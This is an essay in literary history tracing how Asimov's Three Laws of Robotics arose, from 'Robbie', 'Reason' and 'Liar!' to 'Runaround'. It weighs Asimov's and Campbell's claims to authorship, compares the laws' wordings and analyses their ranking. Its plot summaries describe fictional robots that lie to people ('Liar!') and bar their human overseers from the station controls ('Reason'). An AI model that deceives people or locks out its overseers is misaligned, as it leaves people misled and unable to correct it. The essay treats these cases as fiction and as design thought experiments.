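# The Origin of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and Their First Statement in "Runaround" (1942)

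## The robot stories before the laws: "Robbie", "Reason" and "Liar!"

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Asimov first set out all three together in "Runaround", a short story in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. He had started writing about robots almost three years earlier, at first without any laws and then with a single unnumbered one.

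Asimov began as a student at Columbia University in New York, selling stories to science fiction magazines to help pay his tuition. The leading magazine was *Astounding*, a monthly whose editor, John W. Campbell, had firm ideas about how to imagine a future. In his May 1941 editorial, Campbell praised Robert Heinlein for setting story after story in one charted history of the future, and compared a world invented for a single story to a stage setting. Asimov's robot stories also came to share a world, and its central technology is the positronic brain.

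The positronic brain is a fictional device, and Asimov explained little of its physics. In "Reason", published in the April 1941 issue of Astounding, it is a globe with a thin platinum-plated skin. Its makers calculate the paths inside it beforehand, which gives the robot what amounts to "a pre-natal education", so whatever restrains the robot is already in its brain when someone first switches it on. According to a character in "Liar!", making one of these brains takes 75,234 separate operations.

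Asimov revised several of the stories for his 1950 collection *I, Robot* and added the laws to plots that had originally done without them. Anyone dating a law's first appearance therefore has to distinguish the magazine text of a story, printed between 1940 and 1942, from the 1950 book text.

### Menace, pathos and engineering

In the stock robot plot of the 1930s, an inventor builds a robot that destroys him. The plot follows Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, and its usual moral is that some things are better left unknown. Asimov was tired of the plot and disagreed with the moral. He granted in 1964 that knowledge has its dangers, but he thought the sensible response was to use knowledge as a barrier against them.

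In *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov sorted the robot stories he had read as a teenager into two classes. The larger class, which he called Robot-as-Menace, bored him. He was charmed by the smaller class, Robot-as-Pathos, in which cruel humans mistreat lovable robots. While writing his first robot story, he began to see another possibility, robots as "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers". Engineers would fit safety features, so the robots would not be a menace. They would also build each robot for a particular job, so there would be no special reason to pity it.

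Asimov recalled this more than forty years later, and he said the vision had been dim at the time. "Robbie" fits that description, since it is mostly pathos. But the engineering idea made it harder to create a plot. If the robot cannot turn on its maker, the trouble has to come from somewhere else, and with each of the three stories its source gets closer to the safeguard itself.

### "Robbie"

Two stories that reached newsstands in late 1938 prompted Asimov to write about robots. One was "I, Robot" by Eando Binder, the pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, in the January 1939 issue of *Amazing Stories*. Its narrator, Adam Link, is a gentle robot falsely accused of murdering its maker, which robots in the stock plot really did. A heavy falling object kills the inventor, but the housekeeper assumes that the robot murdered him, and armed men hunt it. The other story was Lester del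 Rey's "Helen O'Loy", about a robot so like a woman that she falls in love with her creator and becomes his ideal wife.

Accounts differ on how soon Asimov took up the idea. He recalled in 1979 that he began "Robbie" two months after reading Binder's story. The usual chronology puts the gap at about half a year, from late 1938, when the issue went on sale, to 10 June 1939, the starting date Asimov gave from his own records. These can both be right if he didn't read the magazine until April. In another account, he started three days after meeting the Binders at a science fiction club in Queens on 3 May, which conflicts with the June date. The June date is the most reliable, because it comes from written records and because Campbell rejected the story later that month.

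Campbell objected that "Robbie" resembled "Helen O'Loy" too closely. Asimov's friend Frederik Pohl, who briefly acted as his agent, could not place it either. In October 1939 Pohl became editor of two magazines with almost no budget, and the following March he bought the story himself. Asimov's *Robbie* (1940) appeared in the September issue of *Super Science Stories* (pp. 67–77) under Pohl's title, "Strange Playfellow". Asimov hated the title and restored "Robbie" in 1950.

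Robbie is a mute robot nursemaid who looks after a small girl named Gloria Weston. Her mother distrusts him. She worries that Gloria avoids other children and that a loose part will one day make the robot go berserk. Her husband gives in and returns Robbie to the factory, and the parents offer Gloria a collie instead, but she pines for Robbie. A trip to New York makes things worse, because she thinks they are going there to look for him. At a museum she asks an immobile "Talking Robot" whether it has seen a robot like itself, and the question makes it break down. Finally her father arranges a tour of a factory where robots assemble other robots. Gloria sees Robbie at work and runs to him across the path of a moving vehicle, and he pulls her clear. Mrs. Weston works out that her husband planned the meeting, though not the danger, and lets Robbie stay.

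The trouble in "Robbie" comes from human fear, which the robot has done nothing to provoke. In the magazine text, his design restrains him. Weston tells his wife that the makers created Robbie's whole mentality for one purpose, to keep a child company, and that "He just can't help being faithful and loving and kind." Weston is describing Robbie's character and states no rule. That character explains the rescue quite well, since a nursemaid built to be devoted to a child would pull her out of the way of a vehicle.

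In *I, Robot* (1950), Asimov kept this speech from the 1940 printing and added another a few lines later. When Mrs. Weston raises the danger of a malfunction, her husband reminds her of the long talk they had about the First Law of Robotics when they bought the robot. He says a robot would stop working altogether long before enough went wrong to alter that law, so harm to a human is "a mathematical impossibility". Other changes tied the story to the later ones. Asimov changed the Finmark Robot Corporation to U.S. Robots, moved the date from 1982 to 1998, and gave Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist of "Liar!", a brief appearance as a student. He also replaced Robbie's tentacles with hands and added Mrs. Weston's complaint about bad feeling in the village toward the robot.

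The repair is only partial, because Weston mentions the half of the First Law that forbids harm, while the rescue at the climax is an instance of the inaction clause, which forbids a robot to stand by while a human comes to harm. Robbie is also not especially obedient in the book text. He keeps dodging Gloria when she squeals at him to stand still, and when she asks for a ride, he shakes his head three times, until she threatens to tell him no more stories. This could be play, but it reads as if Asimov had not yet thought of a Second Law.

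### "Reason"

Campbell bought the next story, "Reason". It takes place on Solar Station #5, which collects energy from the Sun and beams it to the planets. A week before the story opens, two engineers, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, put together a new type of robot, QT 1, or "Cutie", meant to take over the station from human executives.

In "Reason", the robot Cutie refuses to believe that Powell and Donovan made him. Like Descartes, he starts from the certainty that he exists because he thinks. He adds the premise that no being can create another superior to itself. He argues that humans are soft, eat inefficiently and pass into a coma every day, while he runs on electricity and never sleeps. He concludes that his maker must be something greater, and settles on the station's Energy Converter, which he calls the Master. He converts the other robots to this belief. When Donovan spits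 on part of the machinery, Cutie bars both men from the control room and the engine room, and two robots carry Donovan out.

An electron storm is approaching, and if it throws the Earth beam out of focus, the beam will incinerate hundreds of square miles. The engineers assemble a second robot in front of Cutie to persuade him that humans make robots, but he replies that they have merely put together parts the Master supplied. He dismisses the station's books as something the Master wrote to comfort lesser minds. Powell realizes that logic can prove anything if you choose your postulates, and that he can't change Cutie's. After the storm passes, Powell finds from the record sheets that the robot has held the beam steady to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond of arc, a hundred times finer than the error that would have caused a disaster. Cutie doesn't know that he has saved anyone, and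 kept the dials level because he believed the Master wished it. Powell decides that the robot's beliefs make no difference, and proposes sending new QT models to learn the cult before they go to other stations.

No character in the April 1941 text of "Reason" mentions a First Law or any numbered rule. The story's safeguards are vaguer. The designers of the brain have excluded "all possible permutations that might lead to anger or hate", and Donovan complains that the robots are "guaranteed to be subordinate". Powell answers that they are subordinate, to their Master. The robots are as obedient as guaranteed, but they obey the Master instead of the humans.

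A remark of Powell's is stronger evidence than the missing phrase. When Donovan suggests disabling Cutie with nitric acid, Powell calls him a dope, because even if they got close enough, the other robots would take the two of them apart. Powell knows these machines professionally, and he takes it for granted that they might kill him. Asimov could hardly have written that line with the First Law in mind. Cutie does treat the men kindly, promises them food and shelter for as long as they last, and professes a sort of affection for them. The people on Earth, however, are safe because holding the beam steady is part of his job.

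For the 1950 book text, Asimov added a passage that uses the laws to explain Cutie's conduct, since keeping the beam steady protects human beings. In the 1941 magazine text, which has no such passage, Powell simply points out that the robot follows dials, instruments and graphs, as he and Donovan always had. The addition fits awkwardly because Cutie does not believe that the people on Earth exist, and it is hard to see how he can be acting on a duty to protect them. The 1941 explanation is better because it needs no such duty.

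### "Liar!" and the first printed law

"Liar!", published one month after "Reason", has a robot with a built-in rule. RB 34, or "Herbie", is the thirty-fourth of his model at U. S. Robot & Mechanical Men, Inc., and some accident in assembly has left him able to read minds. The four people who know are the director, Alfred Lanning; the mathematician Peter Bogert; Milton Ashe, a young officer of the company; and the "robopsychologist" Susan Calvin. They set out to discover what went wrong.

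Herbie tells Calvin, Bogert and Lanning what each of them wants to hear. Calvin, who is thirty-eight and thinks herself plain, is secretly in love with Ashe. Herbie assures her that Ashe loves her too, and that the pretty blonde who once visited him is only a cousin. Bogert wants Lanning's job, and Herbie tells him that Lanning has already resigned and named him as successor. Herbie also tells Bogert that he is the better mathematician of the two of them. Lanning is quarrelling with Bogert over an equation, and Herbie gives him a page of calculations that proves him right. Then Ashe tells Calvin that he is going to marry the blonde. Bogert taunts Lanning with the resignation, and the two men confront the robot, who falls silent.

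In "Liar!", Calvin works out why the robot Herbie lies. She reminds the others of "the fundamental law impressed upon the positronic brain of all robots", and Bogert recites it, "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way", adding that it holds "even when such injury is directly ordered by another human." Calvin asks what kind of injury. Bogert says any kind, which concedes her point, because hurt feelings and lost hopes are injuries too. An ordinary robot would never notice them, but Herbie reads minds, so the law that only stops other robots from causing physical harm also compels him to lie.

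The First Law first appeared in print in "Liar!", on page 53 of the May 1941 text. Some later accounts credit it instead to "Strange Playfellow" or "Reason", but Weston's speech about the law in the former dates from 1950, and the April 1941 text of "Reason" has no such law. The claims for these two earlier stories may come from readers who knew them from the book.

Unlike the final version, the 1941 law is not called "First", and there is no second or third law for it to outrank. Bogert's closing words do already place it above orders. "Runaround" moves that idea into the Second Law as an exception clause, the phrase that makes a lower law yield to a higher one. The law in "Liar!" forbids only injuring people and has no inaction clause.

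Without an inaction clause, a robot should be able to escape any dilemma by doing nothing. Herbie tries this in "Liar!" when he is asked outright whether Lanning has resigned. He cannot say yes without hurting Lanning or no without hurting Bogert, so he gives at most a faint shake of the head, and does not answer even when ordered to. Herbie also knows what went wrong in his assembly, but telling the two men would hurt them, because they cannot bear to have a machine solve what they could not. Lanning offers to leave the room, but he would still know where the answer came from. Yet the men also want the solution, and Calvin gets Herbie to agree that withholding it hurts them too, so he can no longer avoid harm by staying silent. She repeats that he must tell them and that he must not, until he screams and collapses. She says he is not dead, "merely insane".

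Herbie's law does not let him compare one hurt with another and choose the smaller. It forbids both absolutely, so he breaks down. The scene also depends on the idea that failing to act can count as injuring someone, which the law printed in 1941 does not contain. In the magazine version, Calvin therefore has to construct the trap by argument. In the 1950 book text, Asimov had Bogert recite the finished First Law instead of the 1941 sentence, and the trap follows from its inaction clause.

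Calvin also drives Herbie insane on purpose, out of humiliation, and Lanning tells her so. Herbie never attacks anyone, as the robot in the stock plot would, and the cruelty in the story is human. But he does hurt Calvin, because a safety feature works as its designers intended, and the trouble in "Runaround" arises in the same way.

### Publication order and the word "robotics"

"Liar!" also contains the earliest recorded use of "robotics", according to the *Oxford English Dictionary*. On page 44 Lanning remarks that mind reading would be "the most important advance in robotics in decades", if they knew how it had happened, and Calvin uses the word again later. Asimov was proud of having coined the word, which he did unknowingly because he supposed it already existed, but he mistakenly placed its first use in "Runaround", which was published ten months later.

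"Strange Playfellow" was first printed in September 1940, followed by "Reason" in April 1941, "Liar!" in May 1941, "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" in February 1942 and "Runaround" in March 1942. "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" is about a robot built for work on the Moon that gets lost on Earth. Campbell and Asimov had their much-cited conversation about the laws on 23 December 1940, after "Strange Playfellow" had appeared and before "Reason" was printed. Both *I, Robot* and *The Complete Robot* put "Runaround" ahead of "Reason" and "Liar!", so people who read either collection in order see the Three Laws in full before they meet Cutie and Herbie.

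## Who formulated the laws: Asimov, Campbell and earlier printed rules

On 23 December 1940 Asimov, who was twenty, brought Campbell an idea for a story about a robot that could read minds. Campbell made time for writers who lived near his office and gave them suggestions that were closer to commands. After the two men discussed what such a robot might do, Campbell, by Asimov's account, told him that robots have to follow three rules: they can't harm human beings, they have to obey orders without doing harm, and they have to protect themselves "without doing harm or proving disobedient". Alexei Panshin, a historian of science fiction, quotes Campbell's words in a passage reproduced on the reading site 1000Kitap.

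If Campbell worded the rules that way, he already had most of the final structure. The rules are in their final order, and each of the lower two applies only when it doesn't conflict with a rule above it. The inaction clause is missing because Asimov added it later.

It makes sense that this plot raised the subject. A robot that knows what people feel can hurt them in ways an ordinary robot can't, so the writer has to decide what its makers have forbidden it to do. Asimov soon wrote the story and titled it "Liar!".

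### Asimov's versions of the conversation

Almost everything known about the conversation comes from Asimov, and his versions differ. Nearly twenty-four years after it, in *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) presented the laws as something he had devised himself. He wrote that he had "made use of what I called 'The Three Laws of Robotics'" and that he had developed his ideas about robots story by story. He did not mention Campbell in that passage. He also wrote that he began his robot stories in 1940, though he had written "Robbie" in 1939, so he was probably not checking his records.

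He did credit Campbell in the first volume of his autobiography, *In Memory Yet Green* (1979), which is also the source for the date of their conversation. He wrote the book in 1977, thirty-seven years after the conversation, as he recalled in a later memoir, *I. Asimov*. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, he based it on diaries he had kept since early 1938. This makes it the best of his accounts, at least for the date, but a diary is better evidence that a visit took place than of what someone said during it. Campbell's three rules are suspiciously neat, and by 1977 Asimov had been repeating the finished laws for thirty-five years.

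In a 1980 essay, reposted online as *Asimov's 'Robotics' FAQ*, Asimov again named Campbell as the source but linked him to a different story. He wrote that the laws came together "in their present wording" in "Runaround" because Campbell had quoted them to him. He gave no date and did not mention the mind-reading robot. He can't be right about the wording. In *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 33*, Rubin (2012) compared the March 1942 magazine text with the later version, and all three laws differ.

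Asimov again left Campbell out in a magazine article of November 1981, where he called the laws obvious and said that nobody had put them into brief sentences "until I managed to do the job". A year later, in the introduction to *The Complete Robot*, he referred to them as "my" Three Laws. This needn't be a retraction, since he had published them. But his account varied with the occasion, and someone who read only the 1964 or the 1981 version would not learn that Campbell was involved.

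The one earlier acknowledgment is Asimov's dedication of *I, Robot* in 1950 to John W. Campbell, Jr., "who godfathered the robots". It is generous, since Campbell had turned down the first robot story. It is also vague. "Godfathered" implies sponsorship rather than authorship, and Asimov did not mention the laws, so the dedication is consistent with any of the accounts of who formulated them.

### Who deserves the credit

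When Asimov addressed the question directly, he said that Campbell invented the laws. His account deserves some weight because people don't usually misremember the work they expect to be known for as someone else's. In a 1986 television interview, Asimov predicted that of the at least twenty million words he had published, only the sixty or so in the Three Laws would survive for a century. However, he also felt that he owed Campbell a great deal, and gratitude could have distorted his memory.

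According to the 1980 essay, Campbell answered whenever Asimov "accused him" of inventing the laws that they were already in the stories and Asimov hadn't bothered to isolate them. Asimov commented, "Perhaps he was right." The novelist Greg Bear gives a similar account in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*. He writes that Campbell presented the rules as a fait accompli and said he had abstracted them from principles obvious in the stories.

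Each man credited the other, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* also records. In both versions Campbell was the first to say the rules aloud, but the two men disagreed about whether he was making them up or describing what he had read.

Some years later Randall Garrett, a science fiction writer and friend of Asimov's, suggested that the laws came from a symbiotic partnership between Asimov and Campbell. Asimov adopted the idea enthusiastically. Garrett, who was thirteen in December 1940, had no evidence of his own for this attractive compromise.

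Later writers have chosen among the same three positions. Andrew Liptak writes in Kirkus Reviews that the idea of the rules came from Campbell, although Asimov had planted the seeds. According to an EBSCO reference article, Campbell derived the laws from the stories. Roger Clarke, who has analyzed the laws as a possible basis for real machines, says that Asimov formulated them with Campbell. The printed stories are better evidence than any of these accounts.

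### What Campbell could have found in the stories

Before his conversation with Campbell on 23 December 1940, Asimov had written two stories about positronic robots that Campbell could have drawn on, "Robbie" and "Reason". Asimov's 1980 essay lists hints of the laws in both of these and in "Liar!", whose "fundamental law" is by far the strongest hint. But he wrote "Liar!" after the conversation, so it isn't evidence that the rules existed beforehand.

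Asimov saw a hint of the First Law in "Robbie", where Weston says the robot can't help being kind because "He's a machine—made so". He saw a hint of the Second in "Reason", where Donovan complains that the robots are "guaranteed to be subordinate". He named no hint of the Third.

The magazine texts only partly support Campbell on the first rule. Robbie's makers built him to be kind, and Cutie's makers tried to leave anger and hate out of his brain. Campbell could have generalized from this to a rule against harming people, but to draw a strict prohibition from "Reason" he would have had to overlook Powell's warning that if the two men attacked Cutie with acid, the robots would take them apart.

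The same is largely true of the second rule. The makers guarantee obedience, and the plot of "Reason" depends on that guarantee failing the two men who rely on it. Neither story includes Campbell's condition that robots must obey *without doing harm*. The question does not come up, because no one orders a robot to hurt somebody.

The third rule has no precedent in these stories. Robbie runs in front of a moving vehicle to save Gloria, and Asimov does not suggest that self-preservation held him back. The closest passage in "Reason" is again the acid threat, in which the robots would protect one of their own by killing humans, the reverse of what the Third Law allows.

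The ranking is also missing from "Robbie" and "Reason", and it is arguably the cleverest part of the laws. Most people asked what they want from a household machine would say safety, usefulness and durability, but deciding in advance which takes priority when they conflict requires more thought. Campbell's answer to Asimov was therefore too modest. He could have found loose versions of the first two rules in the stories, but if Asimov reported the conversation accurately, Campbell contributed the third rule and the order of priority himself.

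A defender of Campbell could reply that he meant the premise of the stories and not their details. On this view, Asimov treated robots as products designed by engineers, and anyone who thinks that through will arrive at something like the three rules. Asimov later argued that all tools follow similar laws. He may well be right, but then the laws would be implicit in engineering generally and not especially in his fiction.

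Asimov added the laws to "Robbie" and "Reason" for *I, Robot*, about ten years after the conversation, so people who know the stories only from the book will find Campbell's account more convincing than they should.

### From December 1940 to October 1941

Asimov dated the writing of "Runaround" to October 1941, about ten months after he and Campbell talked. The three rules may already have existed as a set during those months, with Asimov still looking for a plot that used the Second and Third Laws. "Liar!" needs only a rule against harm, and the other two would have been clutter. "Runaround" needs the whole list because it sets the Second Law against the Third.

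The change between "Reason" and "Liar!" is more informative. Before the conversation, Asimov's robots had a general tendency to be harmless. In "Liar!", the first robot story he wrote after it, they have a law that forbids any injury to a human and overrides orders. This law combines Campbell's first rule with the limit he placed on the second. The change is what one would expect if Asimov's account is true, but it isn't proof, because the plot of "Liar!" requires such a law and Asimov could have arrived at one without help.

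However, Wikifiction's *Damned Lies and Robotics* (2021) shows, by comparing the two printings, that the rule has no number in the magazine text and that Calvin calls it the "fundamental First Law of Robotics" only in 1950. If Asimov already had a list of three in mind, he might have been expected to number this one, or at least to hint at the others. Perhaps Campbell mentioned the list in passing in December, and Asimov returned to it, or Campbell repeated it, when "Runaround" needed all three. That would also explain why the 1980 essay connects Campbell's recital with "Runaround". This is a guess, but it fits the printed stories and both of Asimov's accounts.

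Asimov wrote "Runaround" in October 1941, after he had had ten months to rework whatever Campbell had said. The wording printed in March 1942 is therefore evidence of what Asimov wrote that October, but only weak evidence of Campbell's words.

### Binder's rule and McGivern's three laws

Other writers had published rules for robots by then. "Adam Link's Vengeance", one of Eando Binder's sequels to "I, Robot", appeared in *Amazing Stories* in February 1940, ten months before the conversation. In it Adam Link thinks, "A robot must never kill a human, of his own free will."

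Binder's rule differs from the First Law in three ways. It forbids killing but not lesser injury. Adam holds it as a moral conviction, so he could presumably break it, whereas Asimov's robots have the First Law built into their brains. The rule's last five words could also allow a robot to kill if someone forced or ordered it to, which Bogert rules out in "Liar!".

Asimov could easily have known the line, since he had met the Binder brothers and admired the first Adam Link story, which had prompted him to write "Robbie". This doesn't show that he borrowed it. Binder printed a rule against robots killing people before Asimov did, but there is no further evidence that he influenced the First Law.

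The other candidate, William P. McGivern's "Sidney, the Screwloose Robot", contains three laws, the same number as Asimov's. It appeared in June 1941 in *Fantastic Adventures*, a companion magazine to *Amazing Stories*. McGivern was a house writer for both magazines. In the story, Sidney's inventors are short of money and hope to win a prize with him at a science convention. They tell him that he must be industrious, efficient and useful, and that these are "the three laws that are to govern your behavior". Sidney turns out to be the laziest robot in the world, because a screw has fallen out of his brain.

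In *The First Three Laws of Robotics* (Black Gate, 2017), Steve Carper drew attention to the passage and made the "heretical suggestion" that Campbell saw the story while checking on the competition, then told Asimov to expand his First Law into three. Carper thought it equally possible that Asimov noticed the story himself. The only evidence he offered for either was the dates and Asimov's habit of reading widely and adapting older ideas.

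The dates are a problem for the version with Campbell. If he listed three rules in December 1940, he did so about six months before McGivern's story went on sale. Carper's theory works only if Asimov misdated the conversation or Campbell mentioned just one or two rules at the time.

Asimov could have read about Sidney before October 1941. He had sold his first published story to *Amazing Stories*, and "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" appeared there in February 1942. But it is unclear what he would have borrowed. McGivern gave a robot three laws before Asimov did, but McGivern's laws are about hard work. They include no ban on harming anyone, no duty of self-protection, and no order of priority. The wording differs too. In the magazine text of "Runaround" that Rubin quotes, Powell lists the laws and then refers back to them as "Rule 1" and "Rules 1 and 2".

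## The wording of the three laws and their order of priority

Powell recites the laws in the shadow of a cliff on Mercury, where he and Donovan are trying to work out why a robot hasn't come back from an errand. He describes them as the rules "built most deeply into a robot's positronic brain" and counts them off on his gloved fingers, and Donovan says "Right!" after each one. Both men already know the laws, so Powell is reciting them for the reader's benefit.

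### The magazine and book versions

Asimov reworded Powell's speech for *I, Robot*, and most people who quote the laws use some form of the later wording. Even a copy of *Runaround* dated 1942 may have the book's wording, as Powell's lines do in the copy in the ML Anthology, an online collection. The 1942 column below comes from Rubin's transcription. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in *Law of Robotics*, places Powell's opening sentence on page 100 of the March 1942 issue but does not quote the laws that follow, so the exact wording in the column depends on Rubin's accuracy.

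| Clause | Magazine text (1942) | Book text (1950) |
|---|---|---|
| First Law, ban on injury | "a robot may not injure a human being under any conditions" | "a robot may not injure a human being" |
| First Law, inaction clause | "must not permit a human being to be injured" by his inaction | "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" |
| Second Law, duty | "a robot must follow all orders given by qualified human beings" | "a robot must obey the orders given it by human beings" |
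| Second Law, exception clause | "as long as they do not conflict with Rule 1" | "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law" |
| Third Law, duty | "a robot must protect his own existence" | "a robot must protect its own existence" |
| Third Law, exception clause | "as long as that does not conflict with Rules 1 and 2" | "as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Laws" |

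Some of the changes affect what a robot would do. The most important is the removal of the word "qualified", which in 1942 limited whose orders a robot had to follow.

In the magazine text, Powell also calls the inaction clause "a corollary" of the ban on injury. The clause doesn't follow from the ban, because a person can watch a stranger drown without having injured anyone. The book just joins the two clauses with "or".

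The 1942 Third Law ends with a slip. Read literally, "Rules 1 and 2" would make self-protection give way only when it conflicted with both rules at once, so an order alone could never send a robot into danger. Asimov can't have meant that, since the plot sets an order against self-protection, and the book version has "or".

Asimov changed the wording in stages. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an intermediate First Law from "Catch That Rabbit", a robot story in the February 1944 *Astounding*. This version already includes "through inaction, allow", but it still uses "to be injured". By 1950 Asimov had changed this to "come to harm", which covers much more than injury.

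Other variants do not change the meaning but help to identify which text someone is quoting. *I, Robot* has "the orders given it". History of Information, in *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics + the Zeroth Law*, prints "given to it" and credits the March 1942 issue, although neither version of Powell's speech has those words. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction prints "obey orders given it", without "the". Asimov once mentioned "the 61 words of the Three Laws", which matches the length of the form with "the orders given it". Adding "to" makes 62, and dropping "the" makes 60.

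The singular "First or Second Law" comes from the list at the front of *I, Robot*, while Powell uses the plural "Laws" in the story. The list is headed "Handbook of Robotics, 56th Edition, 2058 A.D.", which Asimov invented for the book. The date fits the book's frame, in which a reporter interviews Susan Calvin, who was born in 1982 and is seventy-five, in about 2057. Powell speaks in 2015 in the book text and cites no handbook.

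He also calls the laws "Rules of Robotics", even in the book. His exception clauses there refer to the "First Law", but his next speech goes back to "Rule 3" and "Rule 2", apparently because Asimov revised one passage and not the other. The earliest citation of "First Law of Robotics" in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from February 1944. Its earliest citation of "Three Laws of Robotics" is from that December, when *Astounding* remarked that the robot bomb, a pilotless flying bomb then in use, violated all three. That name may therefore have first appeared almost three years after the laws.

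### The inaction clause

The First Law forbids a robot to injure humans, and its inaction clause also requires the robot to rescue them from harm. Because this duty is part of the First Law, the robot must carry it out even if it has been ordered not to or would be destroyed in the process.

In his autobiographical writings, Asimov traced the First Law's inaction clause to "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough. The poem rewrites the Ten Commandments for respectable people who obey the letter of each one while looking for a way around its spirit. Its commandment against killing reads, "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive." A robot forbidden only to injure humans could likewise let them die, and Asimov added the clause to prevent this.

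Asimov showed the importance of the First Law's inaction clause by removing it in "Little Lost Robot" (*Astounding*, March 1947). The story is set at a research base where people work near low levels of radiation. A short exposure does not harm them, but they might forget to leave in time. Robots with the full First Law therefore keep rushing in to save people who are in no danger, and the gamma rays destroy the robots' positronic brains. To prevent this, the makers supply a few robots whose First Law only forbids them to harm humans.

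This solves the problem with the rescues but creates a worse one, which Calvin explains with a falling weight. A robot could drop a heavy weight above a person without breaking the shortened law, because it knows it is fast enough to catch the weight before it lands. Once the weight is falling, the robot can decide not to catch it, since gravity would cause the injury and the shortened law does not forbid inaction.

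The argument depends on the robot dropping the weight first and only then deciding to let it hit someone. If the robot intended this from the start, it would be using the weight to injure the person, and the remaining half of the law should stop it.

The full clause also has a drawback, and the story's premise depends on it. People take small risks all day, and a robot that applied the clause literally could not let anyone climb a ladder. The makers wanted a robot that would tolerate reasonable risks, but they had no wording for that, so they cut the clause.

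### The exception clauses and the strict ranking

The First Law has no exception clause, and the exception clauses in the other two rank the laws strictly, so a higher law always overrides a lower one, however weakly the higher law applies. A robot must disobey any number of orders rather than injure one person slightly, and it must let itself be destroyed rather than ignore a trivial order.

The exception clauses also determine what counts as a violation. A robot that refuses an order to hit someone has not broken the Second Law, because the exception clause removes the duty to obey that order.

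The laws rank a robot's possible actions as if each had a three-digit score. The first digit is 1 if the action injures someone or lets someone come to harm, the second is 1 if it disobeys an order, and the third is 1 if it endangers the robot. Otherwise, each digit is 0. The robot takes the action with the lowest score. An action that harms a person but obeys orders and keeps the robot safe scores 100, while one that disobeys an order and destroys the robot scores 011, so the robot takes the second.

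A robot ordered to injure a bystander will refuse, because obeying would break the First Law while refusing breaks only the Second. Threatening to scrap the robot makes no difference, because refusing would then break the Third Law too, but the First outranks both. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, points out that the First Law also keeps people from using a robot as an accomplice in murder or suicide and limits a robot's self-defense. A robot under attack can protect itself only if it is quick and dexterous enough to do so without hurting the attacker.

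Powell gives the example of a robot ordered to walk into danger. The Third Law would normally make the robot turn back. Once it has been ordered forward, turning back would break the Second Law (scored 010), while going on would break only the Third (scored 001). The Second Law takes priority, so the robot goes on.

An order to self-destruct gets the same two scores, and the robot obeys it too. Clarke concludes that the Second Law appears to require a robot to let people dismantle it, to destroy itself, and even to take itself apart as far as it can. It could refuse if its loss would harm someone, and could generally ask whether the person meant the order. Clarke notes that in a late novel Asimov seems to assume that people would normally need to go to court before destroying a robot, a protection that the Three Laws don't provide.

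If the Second and Third Laws are swapped, a robot must protect itself unless that conflicts with the First Law, and must obey orders only when obeying conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

| Order | Choice under Asimov's ranking | Choice with the Second and Third Laws swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Injure a bystander | Refuses (010 against 100) | Refuses (001 against 100) |
| Walk into danger | Obeys (001 against 010) | Refuses (001 against 010) |
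| Destroy yourself | Obeys (001 against 010) | Refuses (001 against 010) |

If the Third Law outranked the Second, people would be just as safe from the robot, since the First Law would still come first. But the robot could refuse any dangerous job unless refusing would let someone come to harm, and dangerous jobs are the main reason to send a robot to Mercury. Its owners also couldn't count on it to let them dismantle it.

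The magazine's blurb for "Runaround" puts self-preservation above obedience: a robot must react to orders but must also "have sense enough to disobey if the order would destroy it". Under the laws Powell recites in the story, a robot must obey even such an order. The blurb's writer may have been simplifying, or may have found it natural for an expensive machine to protect itself first.

Self-destruction and walking into danger get the same score because the wording doesn't distinguish a slight risk from certain destruction. Powell accounts for such differences when he explains Speedy's behavior in terms of potentials that vary in strength.

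### What the wording leaves open

Clarke treated the stories as thought experiments about a design. Many of the problems he found come from ordinary words that a robot would have to interpret.

"Harm" in the First Law could mean death, a bruise or a disappointment. In "Liar!", Herbie can read minds and treats hurt feelings as harm. Even physical harm calls for judgment. Clarke cites the rescue in "Robbie", where the robot snatches Gloria up at full speed and knocks the breath out of her. Robbie evidently judges that being winded is better than being run over, but the law has no clause that permits a smaller injury to prevent a larger one. Clarke adds that in many of the stories a robot can't act at all without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Such decisions are hard to reconcile with the law's absolute ban on harm.

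A robot's makers could abuse the term "human being" by basing its definition on skin color, height or accent. Their robots could then injure everyone else without breaking any of the three laws. Clarke finds this worry in one of Asimov's late novels, where the robots define a human as any member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The definition can also become too broad. In other stories, robots advanced enough to think about the question decide that they count as human themselves, at least for the purposes of the laws.

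In the book text, the Second Law does not limit whose orders a robot must obey, so a passing vandal could order a robot to jump off a bridge. Clarke quotes a character who asks whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent and intelligent person who doesn't know enough to foresee the result. Two people may also give opposite orders, and the law has no rule for choosing between them.

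The word "qualified" in the 1942 text would exclude the vandal, but someone would then have to decide who is qualified. In a later Asimov story about this problem, robots agree to obey humans who are fit "by mind, character, and knowledge", learn to disregard outward shape when judging fitness, and conclude that the fittest humans they know are each other. Asimov may have dropped "qualified" only to shorten the sentence, but the simpler wording avoids the need to decide who is qualified.

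The First Law can also conflict with itself. If two people are drowning and a robot can reach only one, the inaction clause requires it to save both. Either choice breaks the law equally by leaving someone to come to harm, and there is no higher law to settle the matter. The two halves of the law also conflict when a robot can stop an attacker only by hurting him, since the ban on injury forbids what the inaction clause demands. The magazine text suggests that the ban takes priority, because it holds "under any conditions" and the inaction clause is only a corollary, but in the book text the two halves look equal.

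Asimov's characters don't agree on a solution. Clarke quotes one who insists that a robot may not judge whether a human deserves to die, and a robot in another story that tells a man it must protect him before anyone else. Clarke also imagines a blackmailer who threatens to kill himself unless the robot injures someone. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which forbids harm to humanity as a whole and ranks above the First Law. It could justify sacrificing one person to protect humanity, but it doesn't resolve the case of the two swimmers.

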